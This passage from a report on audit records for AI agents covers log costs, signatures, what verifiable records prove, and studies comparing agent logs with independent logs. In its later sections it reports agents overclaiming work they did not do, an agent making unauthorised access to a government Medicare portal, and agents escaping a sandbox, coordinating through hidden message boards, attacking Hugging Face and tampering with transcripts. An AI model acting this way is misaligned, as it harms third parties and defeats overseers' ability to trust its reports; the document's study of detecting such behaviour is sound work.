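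| What the company keeps for each action | Size | Total over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted record in *Notarized Agents* | 467 bytes | 10 GB |
| Log record of Bindschaedler and colleagues | 512 bytes | 11 GB |
| Signed record of Zhou, without the log behind it | 977 bytes | 21 GB |
| Allowance used above | 2,000 bytes | 44 GB |
| Full input to the model | 200,000 bytes | 4,400 GB |

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, the 44 GB of records would cost about 88 cents a month to store and the full inputs about $88. A company with a million actions a day would pay about $88 a month for the records and nearly $8,800 for the inputs. It could reduce the cost of the inputs considerably by storing each part of a conversation only once, because agents usually resend the whole conversation to the model at each step. Protecting that text, searching it and erasing people's data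 from it are likely to cost more than storing it.

Zhou's auditor also needs an export from the log to check a signed record. The export measured 978 bytes in Zhou's test, but it contains every entry from the start of the day up to the action being checked, so it would be far larger for the last of 10,000 actions in a day. A company should create these exports when an auditor asks for them instead of storing one per action.

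The delay depends heavily on how the software saves the record. Zhou's tool writes each decision to disk and waits for confirmation before letting the agent act, which added a median of 85 milliseconds per call on a laptop. At 10,000 actions a day, that adds up to about 14 minutes across all the company's agents. Zhou didn't measure how much of the delay came from the disk. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a recorder for personal agents, reports a median delay of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, mostly for storage, and says the recorder can handle roughly 390 to 450 actions a second. Both delays are much longer than the 48 microseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, but still short compared with a model call.

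Verification can take longer, because an auditor may want to check the whole log. In *Notarized Agents*, checking 100,000 records took about 32 seconds of processor time, so the 22 million records from six years would take about two hours. Zhou's command takes 174 milliseconds per record, so checking the same 22 million one at a time would take 44 days. Much of that time probably goes to restarting the program for each record, which a version for bulk checks could avoid.

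### Checking a record years later

An auditor in 2032 may need to verify a record that the company signed in 2026 with a key it no longer uses. The auditor needs only the old public key for this, so the company can destroy the private key once it stops signing with it. The company should give an outside party a list of its public keys and the dates it used each one.

If someone steals a private key, the auditor has to separate real records from forgeries. *Notarized Agents* bases this decision on when a public log received each record. If a company revokes a key as of 1 March 2029, the verifier accepts records that reached the log before that date and rejects the rest. A thief can write a 2027 date inside a forged record but can't make the log show that it arrived in 2027. The company has to set the revocation date to the earliest possible date of the theft, or forgeries logged before it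 noticed the theft will pass.

Losing a decryption key is worse than losing a signing key. In *Notarized Agents*, the service encrypts each record for the agent's owner, and an owner who loses the decryption key can never read the old records. The current version of the design has no recovery procedure.

Algorithms also become less secure over time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from the public key, which every record in Sahu's format contains. The computer's owner could then forge records in the company's name with any date. Quantum computers threaten hash functions such as SHA-256 much less, so an anchor that an outsider has held since before the attack would still expose a rewritten history. Before Ed25519 becomes unsafe, the company can have the latest hash in its log timestamped with a post-quantum signature, designed to resist quantum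 computers. Because the records are linked, this timestamp protects every record up to that point.

New records will need their own post-quantum signatures, which are larger. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a U.S. standard from 2024, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Adding one to every record would more than double the 44 GB, though the total would still be small.

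Sahu's format allows a second signature in extra fields, which older verifiers ignore. A verifier that supports the second algorithm must reject a record in which those fields are incomplete. But an attacker who can forge Ed25519 signatures could remove all the extra fields and re-sign the rest of the log, making it look like a log from before second signatures were introduced. The auditor therefore has to know the date from which every record should carry both signatures. Sahu leaves open whether a future version should let signers choose their algorithm.

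Encryption on a public log can't be fixed retroactively, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The records in *Notarized Agents* use the X25519 key exchange, which a quantum computer could break. Anyone who decrypted a record would see the type of action, its result, and unsalted hashes of the input and output, against which they could test guesses.

Zhou's software copies the policy hash from the original decision into the signed record, rather than computing a new one from the policy in force later, and its verifier rejected a substituted policy. As with the policy hash in Gomes Marques's profile, an auditor can check which rules applied only if the company has kept the old policy file. The company should also keep the verifier and the version of the format it was written for, because Internet-Drafts expire and their signing rules change.

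The model is harder to preserve. If a vendor withdraws a hosted model, the company has only a version name and can't rerun the model to investigate a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, about three times as much as six years of signed records. Even with a copy, the same prompt may not produce the same answer, so the company still needs the original output to show what the agent wrote.

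## What does a valid record prove, and what does it leave open?

If a company has kept its log, its old public keys and a working verifier, the log can pass every check years after the agent acted. The reviewer must then decide what this proves about the agent.

### What follows from a valid chain

Suppose the travel agency's five records pass all six checks with a public key that the auditor obtained separately. The auditor can conclude that:

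- someone with access to the agency's private key signed these exact bytes
- the signer put the records in this order
- the bytes have not changed since that signing

The last conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a log that the agency rewrote and re-signed last week would pass too. The log also shows only the order of signing. If an agent makes two tool calls at once, the one that finished first may appear second.

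The conclusions in the table below don't follow from a valid chain.

| What a reviewer might conclude | How it can be wrong although the log is valid | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| The action happened as described | The harness recorded an economy seat, but the airline issued a business-class ticket | The airline's booking record |
| No other action happened | The agent booked a hotel through a tool that the harness doesn't log | The card statement |
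| The clock was right | The signer's clock was a day slow | The airline's time for the same booking |
| The named person took part | The harness copied alice's name from a settings file | A login or approval recorded by another system |

Msebenzi (2026), who specifies another chained format for agent actions, forbids verifiers from treating a record's time as evidence of when the action occurred. Verifiers check only that times don't run backwards by more than an allowed margin, so a clock that is always a day slow passes. Sahu describes the agent and user named in a record as "attribution, not authentication" unless an outside identity system backs them. A valid record also doesn't show which model or prompt produced the action, or that the result was correct, useful or safe.

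Stricter checks on the record itself don't close these gaps. For *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty copies of three synthetic decision records. Schema validation, which checks that a record has the required fields in the right form, rejected every copy with a required field missing and none of the others. It accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were blank. Brandes proposes further mechanical checks, but a well-formed false record passes all of them.

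### What makes a claim checkable

Companies usually want to show more than that a file is intact. They make claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Yue Zhao and colleagues, sets out what it takes to check one. A claim is auditable when the company has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
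- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for deciding

This test comes from professional assurance work, where a practitioner must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting a job. An auditor can tell that the claim "Our agent is safe" fails the test without examining any records. Fixing the terms in advance also stops a company from waiting until after problems occur to choose the version of the policy that its agent followed.

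Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts for a claim that every action in scope meets a policy. The claim is contradicted if the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. A log can pass every signature check while the claim about the agent is undecidable or contradicted.

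The third verdict has a precedent in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011), which treats each fact as true, false or unknown according to the log. Its algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest to be checked when more information arrives. Garg and colleagues applied it to the 84 clauses of HIPAA's Privacy Rule on transmitting patient information. By their estimate, software could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 more. Many of the other conditions depend on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. Garg and colleagues assume the log entries are correct, whereas Zhao and colleagues also ask who wrote them.

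### Two histories, one log

The proofs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* rely on a model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log. The audited party may leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. The model also assumes that if the independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

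A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose an agent needs permission for every email. In one history it sends emails a and b, both with permission. In another it also sends email c without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give both the same verdict on the claim that every email had permission. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". The paper's other impossibility results follow from this lemma.

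The corollary on coverage extends the argument to any set of records. A sound rule can never return "supported" if, whatever happened, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record the rule reads. If the claim is already false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, adding one forbidden action that the agent leaves out of its log would make the claim false without changing any record the rule reads, so the lemma applies.

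According to the corollary on integrity and completeness, signatures, a hash chain and even an anchor held by an outside party can't reveal an action the harness never logged, because the omission changes neither the signed entries nor the anchor. The log passes every check whether or not the action happened. An anchor can still expose a log that someone shortened later. The outside log stores what it receives and has no information of its own about the action, so Msebenzi forbids operators to describe an anchored record as attested by a third party.

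Another corollary extends this reasoning to approvals. If only the audited party's log shows that a person approved an email, including its exact recipient and attachment, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it.

### One exception can refute a claim

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the records show an email within the claim's scope, and a complete, independent list of permissions contains none that covers it. In the model, independent records are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, so the email was sent in every history that fits the records. Any permission for it would be on the list, so the claim is false in all of those histories, no matter which other records are missing.

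A single unauthorised email refutes the claim that an agent sent only authorised ones, even if the records of its other 999 emails are lost. To support the claim, the auditor has to match all 1,000 emails with permissions and have good reason to believe that the agent sent no others. A gateway's log provides that reason only if every email has to pass through the gateway, and an agent that can open a webmail account in a browser may be able to bypass it.

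A company's own signed log is therefore better evidence against the company than for it. The company can hardly disown an entry that records a violation, but a log with no such entries may mean either that the agent behaved well or that the log is incomplete.

The asymmetry is reversed for a duty to act. One reliable delivery record supports the claim that an agent sent a recall notice, but only a complete record of deliveries can refute it. Garg and colleagues proved a related result for logs that are complete up to a given time. Their algorithm detects as early as possible when someone has broken a rule that something must never happen, or fulfilled a rule that something must eventually happen.

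### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a firm whose agent summarises documents from one folder and emails them. The firm's policy, P-7 version 3, covers emails that send attachments to external addresses. Each such email must fall within a grant, a permission issued by an authorization server. The grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

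The auditable claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met this policy. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement that a person approves every external email. An agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of an email, with no attachment, would not violate the policy. A buyer who reads "supported" should check what the claim covers.

Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the gateway that all external email must pass through. The paper works through five states the evidence could be in.

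In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent write to any domain. The claim is undecidable because the configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't record what the agent sent.

State B concerns one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists grant g-5531 for it. The server's record shows that a user named alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records. This email met the policy, but the claim about March remains unsupported until the auditor has matched all the other deliveries.

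In state C, the gateway's log shows that email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no reference to a grant, and the server has no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one, this email contradicts the whole March claim. Alvarez may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the policy requires a grant, and the verdict covers only whether the email complied with the policy.

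In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for email tx-31 and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The verdict for this email is undecidable, because a grant may have existed and been lost with the log. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

This rule is logically right, but it creates a poor incentive, since a company can turn a violation into an open question by losing a log. The paper raises, but doesn't answer, the question of who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. Some regulators have partly answered it, because losing an audit trail can itself be a violation where Part 11 or SEC Rule 17a-4(f) requires a company to keep one.

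In state E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Because nobody outside the firm holds an anchor, someone may also have rewritten the log. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the verdict is undecidable because the policy covers only emails that the agent sent. The auditor could settle the question if the gateway had recorded which program sent each email.

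Zhao and colleagues constructed these records as teaching examples, without running an agent, and have not tested the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or entries, re-signing the shortened log and counting how often the verdicts are right. The proofs don't depend on such a test, but it is needed to show whether the method is useful. If most real claims were undecidable, auditors would learn mainly which records companies had failed to keep.

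### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have long asked separately whether recorded transactions took place and whether the accounts include every transaction they should. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence calls the first occurrence and the second completeness.

Auditors work in opposite directions to test whether recorded sales occurred and whether the ledger is complete, according to a guide for exam candidates from ACCA, an international body for accountants. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the invoices, dispatch notes and orders that support them. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customer orders and looks for them in the ledger.

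In state E, an auditor who started from the agent's log would find all three emails at the gateway and miss the fourth, which can be found only by starting from the gateway's records. Checking signatures tests neither occurrence nor completeness, because it uses only the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared harness logs with an outside record in both directions, so they could detect omissions as well as fabrications.

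A list fixed in advance can sometimes take the place of a second writer. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which concerns evaluations of agents, calls for a sufficient record for each claim and a committed set of items that makes omissions detectable. If a company gives its agent 500 numbered invoices to process, a missing record for invoice 212 is easy to spot, but the list won't reveal a payment that had no invoice.

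Financial audits also allow for materiality, so a trivial error need not change the auditor's opinion. Zhao and colleagues leave materiality and sampling aside, and under their rule one bad email in a million contradicts the claim. A company could instead claim that at least 99% of emails met the policy. One exception would not refute that claim, but to support it the company would still need a complete list of emails to check or sample from.

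### If the second writer is wrong

In this model, both verdicts depend on the assumption that the independent writer is accurate. If the gateway misses some emails, "supported" may be wrong. If the authorization server loses a grant without anyone noticing, "contradicted" may be wrong, because the auditor would mistake a gap (as in state D) for a violation (as in state C).

In the email case, the independent writers also belong to the same firm as the agent. The identity team exports the log of grants, and the IT department exports the gateway's log. Relying on these logs is reasonable when a firm is checking the team that runs its agent. An outside auditor who suspects the firm's management would want a record that management doesn't control, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

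When two sources disagree, the auditor can't assume that either is correct. The PCAOB requires the auditor to perform whatever procedures are needed to resolve the conflict and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit.

*Notarized Agents* proposes that the services an agent calls sign the records, which puts the second writer outside the company. But a service could cooperate with the agent's operator and sign false records, or sign the same event twice so that one booking looks like two. As an additional defence, without a cryptographic guarantee, the paper suggests comparing records from several services. A real trip might leave records at an airline, a hotel and a card company, so a false record from the airline alone would look suspicious. If the agent acts without calling any participating service, no record exists.

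Even when the services are honest, the owner may not get a complete set of records. *Notarized Agents* describes a public log whose operator returns ten records when twenty match the owner's search. All ten pass every check, and nothing in them shows that ten more exist. To guard against this, the owner could download and search the whole log, submit each record to several logs, or use a log that provides a signed statement that its search results are complete. Version 0.1 of the design requires none of these.

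### If the audited party invents entries

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is reasonable when a harness writes each entry automatically from the calls it runs and nobody has tampered with the harness. It is much less safe when an entry repeats the model's own account of its work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. When an agent had not opened every file, its review still explicitly claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported creating a pull request (a proposed code change), although its session log contained no command that would have done so. People falsify records too, and Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues doing so.

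The impossibility results still hold without this assumption, because giving a party more ways to mislead only adds to the histories an auditor has to rule out. But claims become harder to refute. In state C, the gateway's record proves that an email went out, but only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If that log entry could be false and people share the account, the verdict changes from contradicted to undecidable. Few companies would invent evidence against themselves, but an intruder or a disgruntled employee might.

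Made-up entries also make simple counts unreliable. A log with one email left out and one made up has the same total as the gateway's log, so the auditor has to match each email's recipient and attachment between the two logs.

The assumption matters most when the company has to show that its agent did something, because a record of a check that never happened can make neglected work look finished. A record of an email that was never sent doesn't hide an unauthorised email that the gateway recorded. If a drug company claims that its agent compared every batch record with the weighing records, a signed entry that repeats the agent's statement is poor evidence. The weighing system's own log of which records the agent opened would be better, although it wouldn't prove that the agent compared the figures correctly.

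## How often do agents' own records mislead, and what catches it?

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a valid log can leave out actions, but its proofs don't show how often this happens or whether a careful reader would notice. Dai and colleagues measured both with coding agents.

The researchers used five harnesses: three products for software developers (Aider, cline and opencode) and two research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each harness worked on 14 programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks use small new programs to reproduce faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs.

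Every harness attempted every task twice, which gave 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and another 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A third set of 84 runs used GPT-5.5 with aider, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Software outside the harness logged each run, so the researchers could check the harness's own record against that log.

### False records with valid chains

The 28 planted falsehoods mentioned earlier, which a hash chain missed, come from this study. Aider kept the chain over its own log. Dai and colleagues made it leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14.

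That test shows what a chain misses, but it doesn't measure how often harnesses write false records on their own. SWE-agent provides some evidence of that, because it lost entries without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It does the same with some calls whose arguments it doesn't accept. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

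SWE-agent never ran the rejected calls, so they changed no files, but the missing entries would have shown what the agent tried to do. That can matter as much to a reviewer as the blocked call to `delete_database` in Farley's sample record. The saved file gives no sign that an entry is missing.

Of the 365 unaltered records compared with the outside log, 33 (about 9%) would mislead a reader. This is not a general error rate for agents, because SWE-agent wrote fewer than a quarter of the records but nearly all of the misleading ones. The rate for the other four harnesses was close to zero. To learn the rate for its own harness, a company would have to compare that harness's records with an outside log.

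### What sixteen frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen frameworks keep no log that only grows. The other three do, but each framework writes its own log, and the one that adds a checksum computes it itself.

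A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this finding.

The result covers only what the frameworks provide by default, and a company can still put a gateway around any of them and log the traffic there. Thirteen of the 16 frameworks come from a survey of coding agents, and the researchers excluded software without public source code, such as Claude Code. The audit is therefore weak evidence about commercial agents for hospitals or drug factories. A buyer of such a product should ask the vendor who or what writes the log.

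### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

To test readers, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or added one for something that never happened. Three language models read the originals and the copies in separate sessions. Twenty volunteers also took part. Three of them read each copy, and the majority decided.

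The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to a hypothetical archive of 1,000 records, of which someone has altered 100.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged | Altered records caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 49 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 49 | 180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 85 | 375 |
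| People, by majority | 37% | 10% | 37 | 86 |

Gemini caught the most altered records because it flagged so many records. In the hypothetical archive, an auditor who followed up its warnings would investigate 460 records to find 85 altered ones. About half of Sonnet's warnings would be correct, but it would miss half of the altered records.

These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsy ones would be easier to catch. The researchers fixed their alteration script five times, until Sonnet could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. DeepSeek still picked correctly in 61% of pairs, so the changes were not perfectly hidden. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

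Larger changes were no easier to notice than small ones. Removed entries were especially hard to notice. Sonnet noticed 39% of removed entries and 66% of added ones, while DeepSeek noticed 22% of removed entries and 80% of added ones.

In a separate test, the researchers asked the same two models directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the runs. Neither model could tell records with a missing reply from complete ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 complete ones. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, and 5 of 13 complete ones.

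Records are still useful for finding out what went wrong. The three models correctly identified the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the harness's record, but in at most 17% when they had only the final code. A correct diagnosis doesn't mean that the record is reliable, though, and the models overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Gemini labelled 96% of its citations this way, compared with 41% under a mechanical rule. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 87% and 69% for Sonnet.

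A second agent that reviews a company's audit trails can sort entries and suggest causes, but the company shouldn't accept the agent's assurance that the evidence is independent.

### A second log, compared in both directions

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have other software record the same run and then compare the two records mechanically. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they placed the outside log at those two boundaries.

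A proxy passes messages between the harness and the model and saves every request and reply. Another program records each process that starts and each file that changes in the environment. A hash chain links the log entries, and a public timestamp service timestamps the latest entry. The harness cannot write to this log. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the only network route out of the harness's sandbox led through the proxy, so the harness couldn't reach the model without the proxy recording it.

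The comparison works in two directions:

- Starting from the outside log, the software looks for each entry in the harness's record. If the proxy saved a reply with three tool calls and SWE-agent's record lacks it, the software reports an omission.
- Starting from the harness's record, the software looks for each entry in the outside log. If aider's record ends with a statement that all tests passed and the proxy saved no such sentence from the model, the software reports an entry without a source. A rewritten entry also shows up this way.

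Financial auditors use the same two directions to test completeness and occurrence. The comparison here needs no judgement from a person or a model. For each harness, a programmer writes a 15- to 26-line rule that splits the record into entries. The programmer also lists exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds, such as an error message it sends back to the model.

Giving the outside log to the model readers instead was much less useful. On the Sonnet runs, it changed the share of cases in which they named the fault by at most two percentage points. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the log helped the model readers spot alterations.

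### How well the comparison works

Besides aider's 28 false records, the comparison caught most of the altered copies, as the table shows.

| Records | Conditions | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet runs | The software could consult the original | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs | One record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
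| GPT-5.5 runs | One record at a time, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 result is the most convincing, because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions before any of those records existed. The software reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent had actually dropped those calls, so these were not false alarms. With only 84 records, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 4%. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the log of a different run, the software flagged all of them.

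The DeepSeek result needs more caution. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. The researchers had exempted this output for one harness, and after reading the records they extended the exemption to two more. The extension is reasonable, but an auditor using the original list would have followed dozens of false leads. A company that adopts this method should expect to adjust the exemptions for each new harness, and should do this on test runs before relying on the results.

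Later runs of cline and opencode under the fixed rules gave similar figures. The software found 52 of 56 alterations, and the check for added or rewritten entries flagged none of the 56 clean records. In another test, an adversary who knew the rules got some false entries past the checks. The researchers then closed that gap, which caused a few false alarms.

### Who can vouch for the second log?

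The operator who runs the outside log could rewrite it along with the harness's record. Outside timestamps limit this, and the model provider may hold a copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the outside log byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings on all 84 runs when it used these copies instead of the outside log.

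An auditor who distrusts a company could therefore ask the provider for its copies, but would have to do so before the provider deletes them. The copies also cover only the model's inputs and outputs.

In another experiment, software placed between the harness and its test program reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and to the record. The model-side log and the harness's record then contained the same false result, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The environment-side log contained the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. Checking this code exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

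The second log takes about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each harness. It needs to hold only slightly more data than the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.8 times as much because it kept every rewrite of certain files.

### What the comparison cannot check

The final tool output causes false alarms, and the method also can't check its content, because the environment-side log holds only the exit code of the process that produced it. One of the two alterations that the software missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was to a final output. For a business agent, the last output may matter most. If a run ends when the agent posts an accrual, the harness could record the entry as accepted when the accounting system had refused it. An auditor would have to check the accounting system itself to catch this.

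The comparison also does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, because no other party has a record of them. If the travel agency's harness put a request for business class in the prompt when the customer had asked for economy, both logs would contain the same wrong request.

These tests ran on a single computer, where software can watch every process and file. An agent that books flights or opens patient charts acts on other organisations' systems or on separate servers. To check its actions there, the company would need the airline's or the record system's log, or a gateway that all such requests must pass through.

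The study's seven-minute coding tasks also produced short records. An agent that works for days could generate thousands of entries per record, with more chances for false alarms. The research team was the only operator in the study and had no reason to obstruct the comparison.

### The Medicare portal breach

Someone also has to decide to look at the records. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give an idea of how long that can take.

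In June, OpenAI asked an unreleased research model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the figure and gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, runs that service. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access was unauthorised and apologises for how it handled the incident.

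The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips at Services Australia | 83 |
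| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI evidently had records of the run throughout, because it discovered the breach by reviewing old runs, of which there were billions. It began that review only after the Hugging Face incident in July, so the first 54 days passed before anyone looked in the right place. Signing the records would not have shortened that delay, but an automatic alert when an agent gained access to a government server might have shortened it.

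Services Australia was able to keep a second record of the agent's actions, since the agent ran commands on its server. Servers commonly log the requests they receive, so the agency may have had its own evidence from the first day. But it started investigating only after it noticed OpenAI's email.

OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The statement it published 18 days later, most of which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia could not have caught this discrepancy from the email without its own server's logs or the "supporting evidence" that OpenAI offered to provide.

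The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies that publish health or crime statistics. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings. OpenAI could list what they had retrieved but said it was unclear how much should have been accessible, because that depended on the policies of the state's health information agency.

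*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an inquiry by Australia's prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It notes that AI developers are best able to see how their models behave, and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Such a rule would help outsiders who hold some of the evidence and don't know that the rest exists, but the deadline would have to allow for the time before a developer notices the incident.

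### The Hugging Face incident

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was part of a large group. OpenAI says in its technical report that it was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet, with some safeguards switched off.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates the events from a conference talk by OpenAI. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared store for software packages. They continued for nearly eight weeks, until their activity overloaded the store on 4 July and caused an outage. OpenAI then deleted the messages and revoked the credentials the agents had misused.

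The agents rebuilt the message board within days. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI learned that it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found they already had been, because the attackers had used them against Hugging Face. The connection therefore came from a record outside OpenAI, not from its own logs. Willison was already writing about OpenAI's role on 22 July, so the discovery came at most about two weeks after the start of that period. This was much faster than in the Medicare case, where the affected organisation had not raised an alarm.

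The records included OpenAI's transcripts of the agents' runs, the messages the agents had written in the store, and Hugging Face's evidence from its own systems. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* concludes from the agents' attempts to tamper with transcripts that evidence about agents should not depend only on records that the agents can influence.

Those records did not immediately make clear what had gone wrong. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

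For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days examining evidence at OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the analysis and restricted it to events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the first two months of messages. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

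Dai and colleagues' method would have been harder to apply here. Their log was reliable partly because the sandbox had a single exit, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of their own sandbox. The provider's copies of the model calls would not have been independent either, because OpenAI both provided the model and ran the agents. An auditor who wanted a second set of records, written outside OpenAI's control, would have had to get it from Hugging Face and the other organisations whose systems the agents had reached.

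## Does the record show who authorised the action, and why?

An organisation can record which credential an agent used to reach its systems, but its records rarely show whether anyone had permitted the action or what led the model to choose it. The agent's own log often combines all three in one entry.

Suppose the travel agency's agent books a business-class seat on flight QF11 for a customer who wanted economy. The entry contains the agency's account with the airline, the customer's name and a few sentences of the model's reasoning. Any of these can be accurate even if the others are misleading.

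| What a reviewer wants to know | What the log contains | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the agent use? | The agency's account name | The airline's login record |
| Which person or policy permitted the booking? | The customer's name | A separate system's record of the approval, or the policy in force |
| What led the model to choose business class? | The model's written reasoning | The saved input, and tests that vary it |

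### Names and keys

A name in a signed record is only the signer's assertion, as with alice in Sahu's sample log. Dembowski's (2026) draft record format defines the field for the person or organisation behind the agent's keys as "an opaque string". A verifier can confirm that nobody has changed the string, but not that the person or organisation exists or agreed to anything.

The credential may not identify anyone either. Many agents connect with an API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against using such keys to identify agents. If three agents share one, the airline can't tell which of them made a booking, just as the hospital couldn't tell which program had used its shared account.

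### From an approval to a tool call

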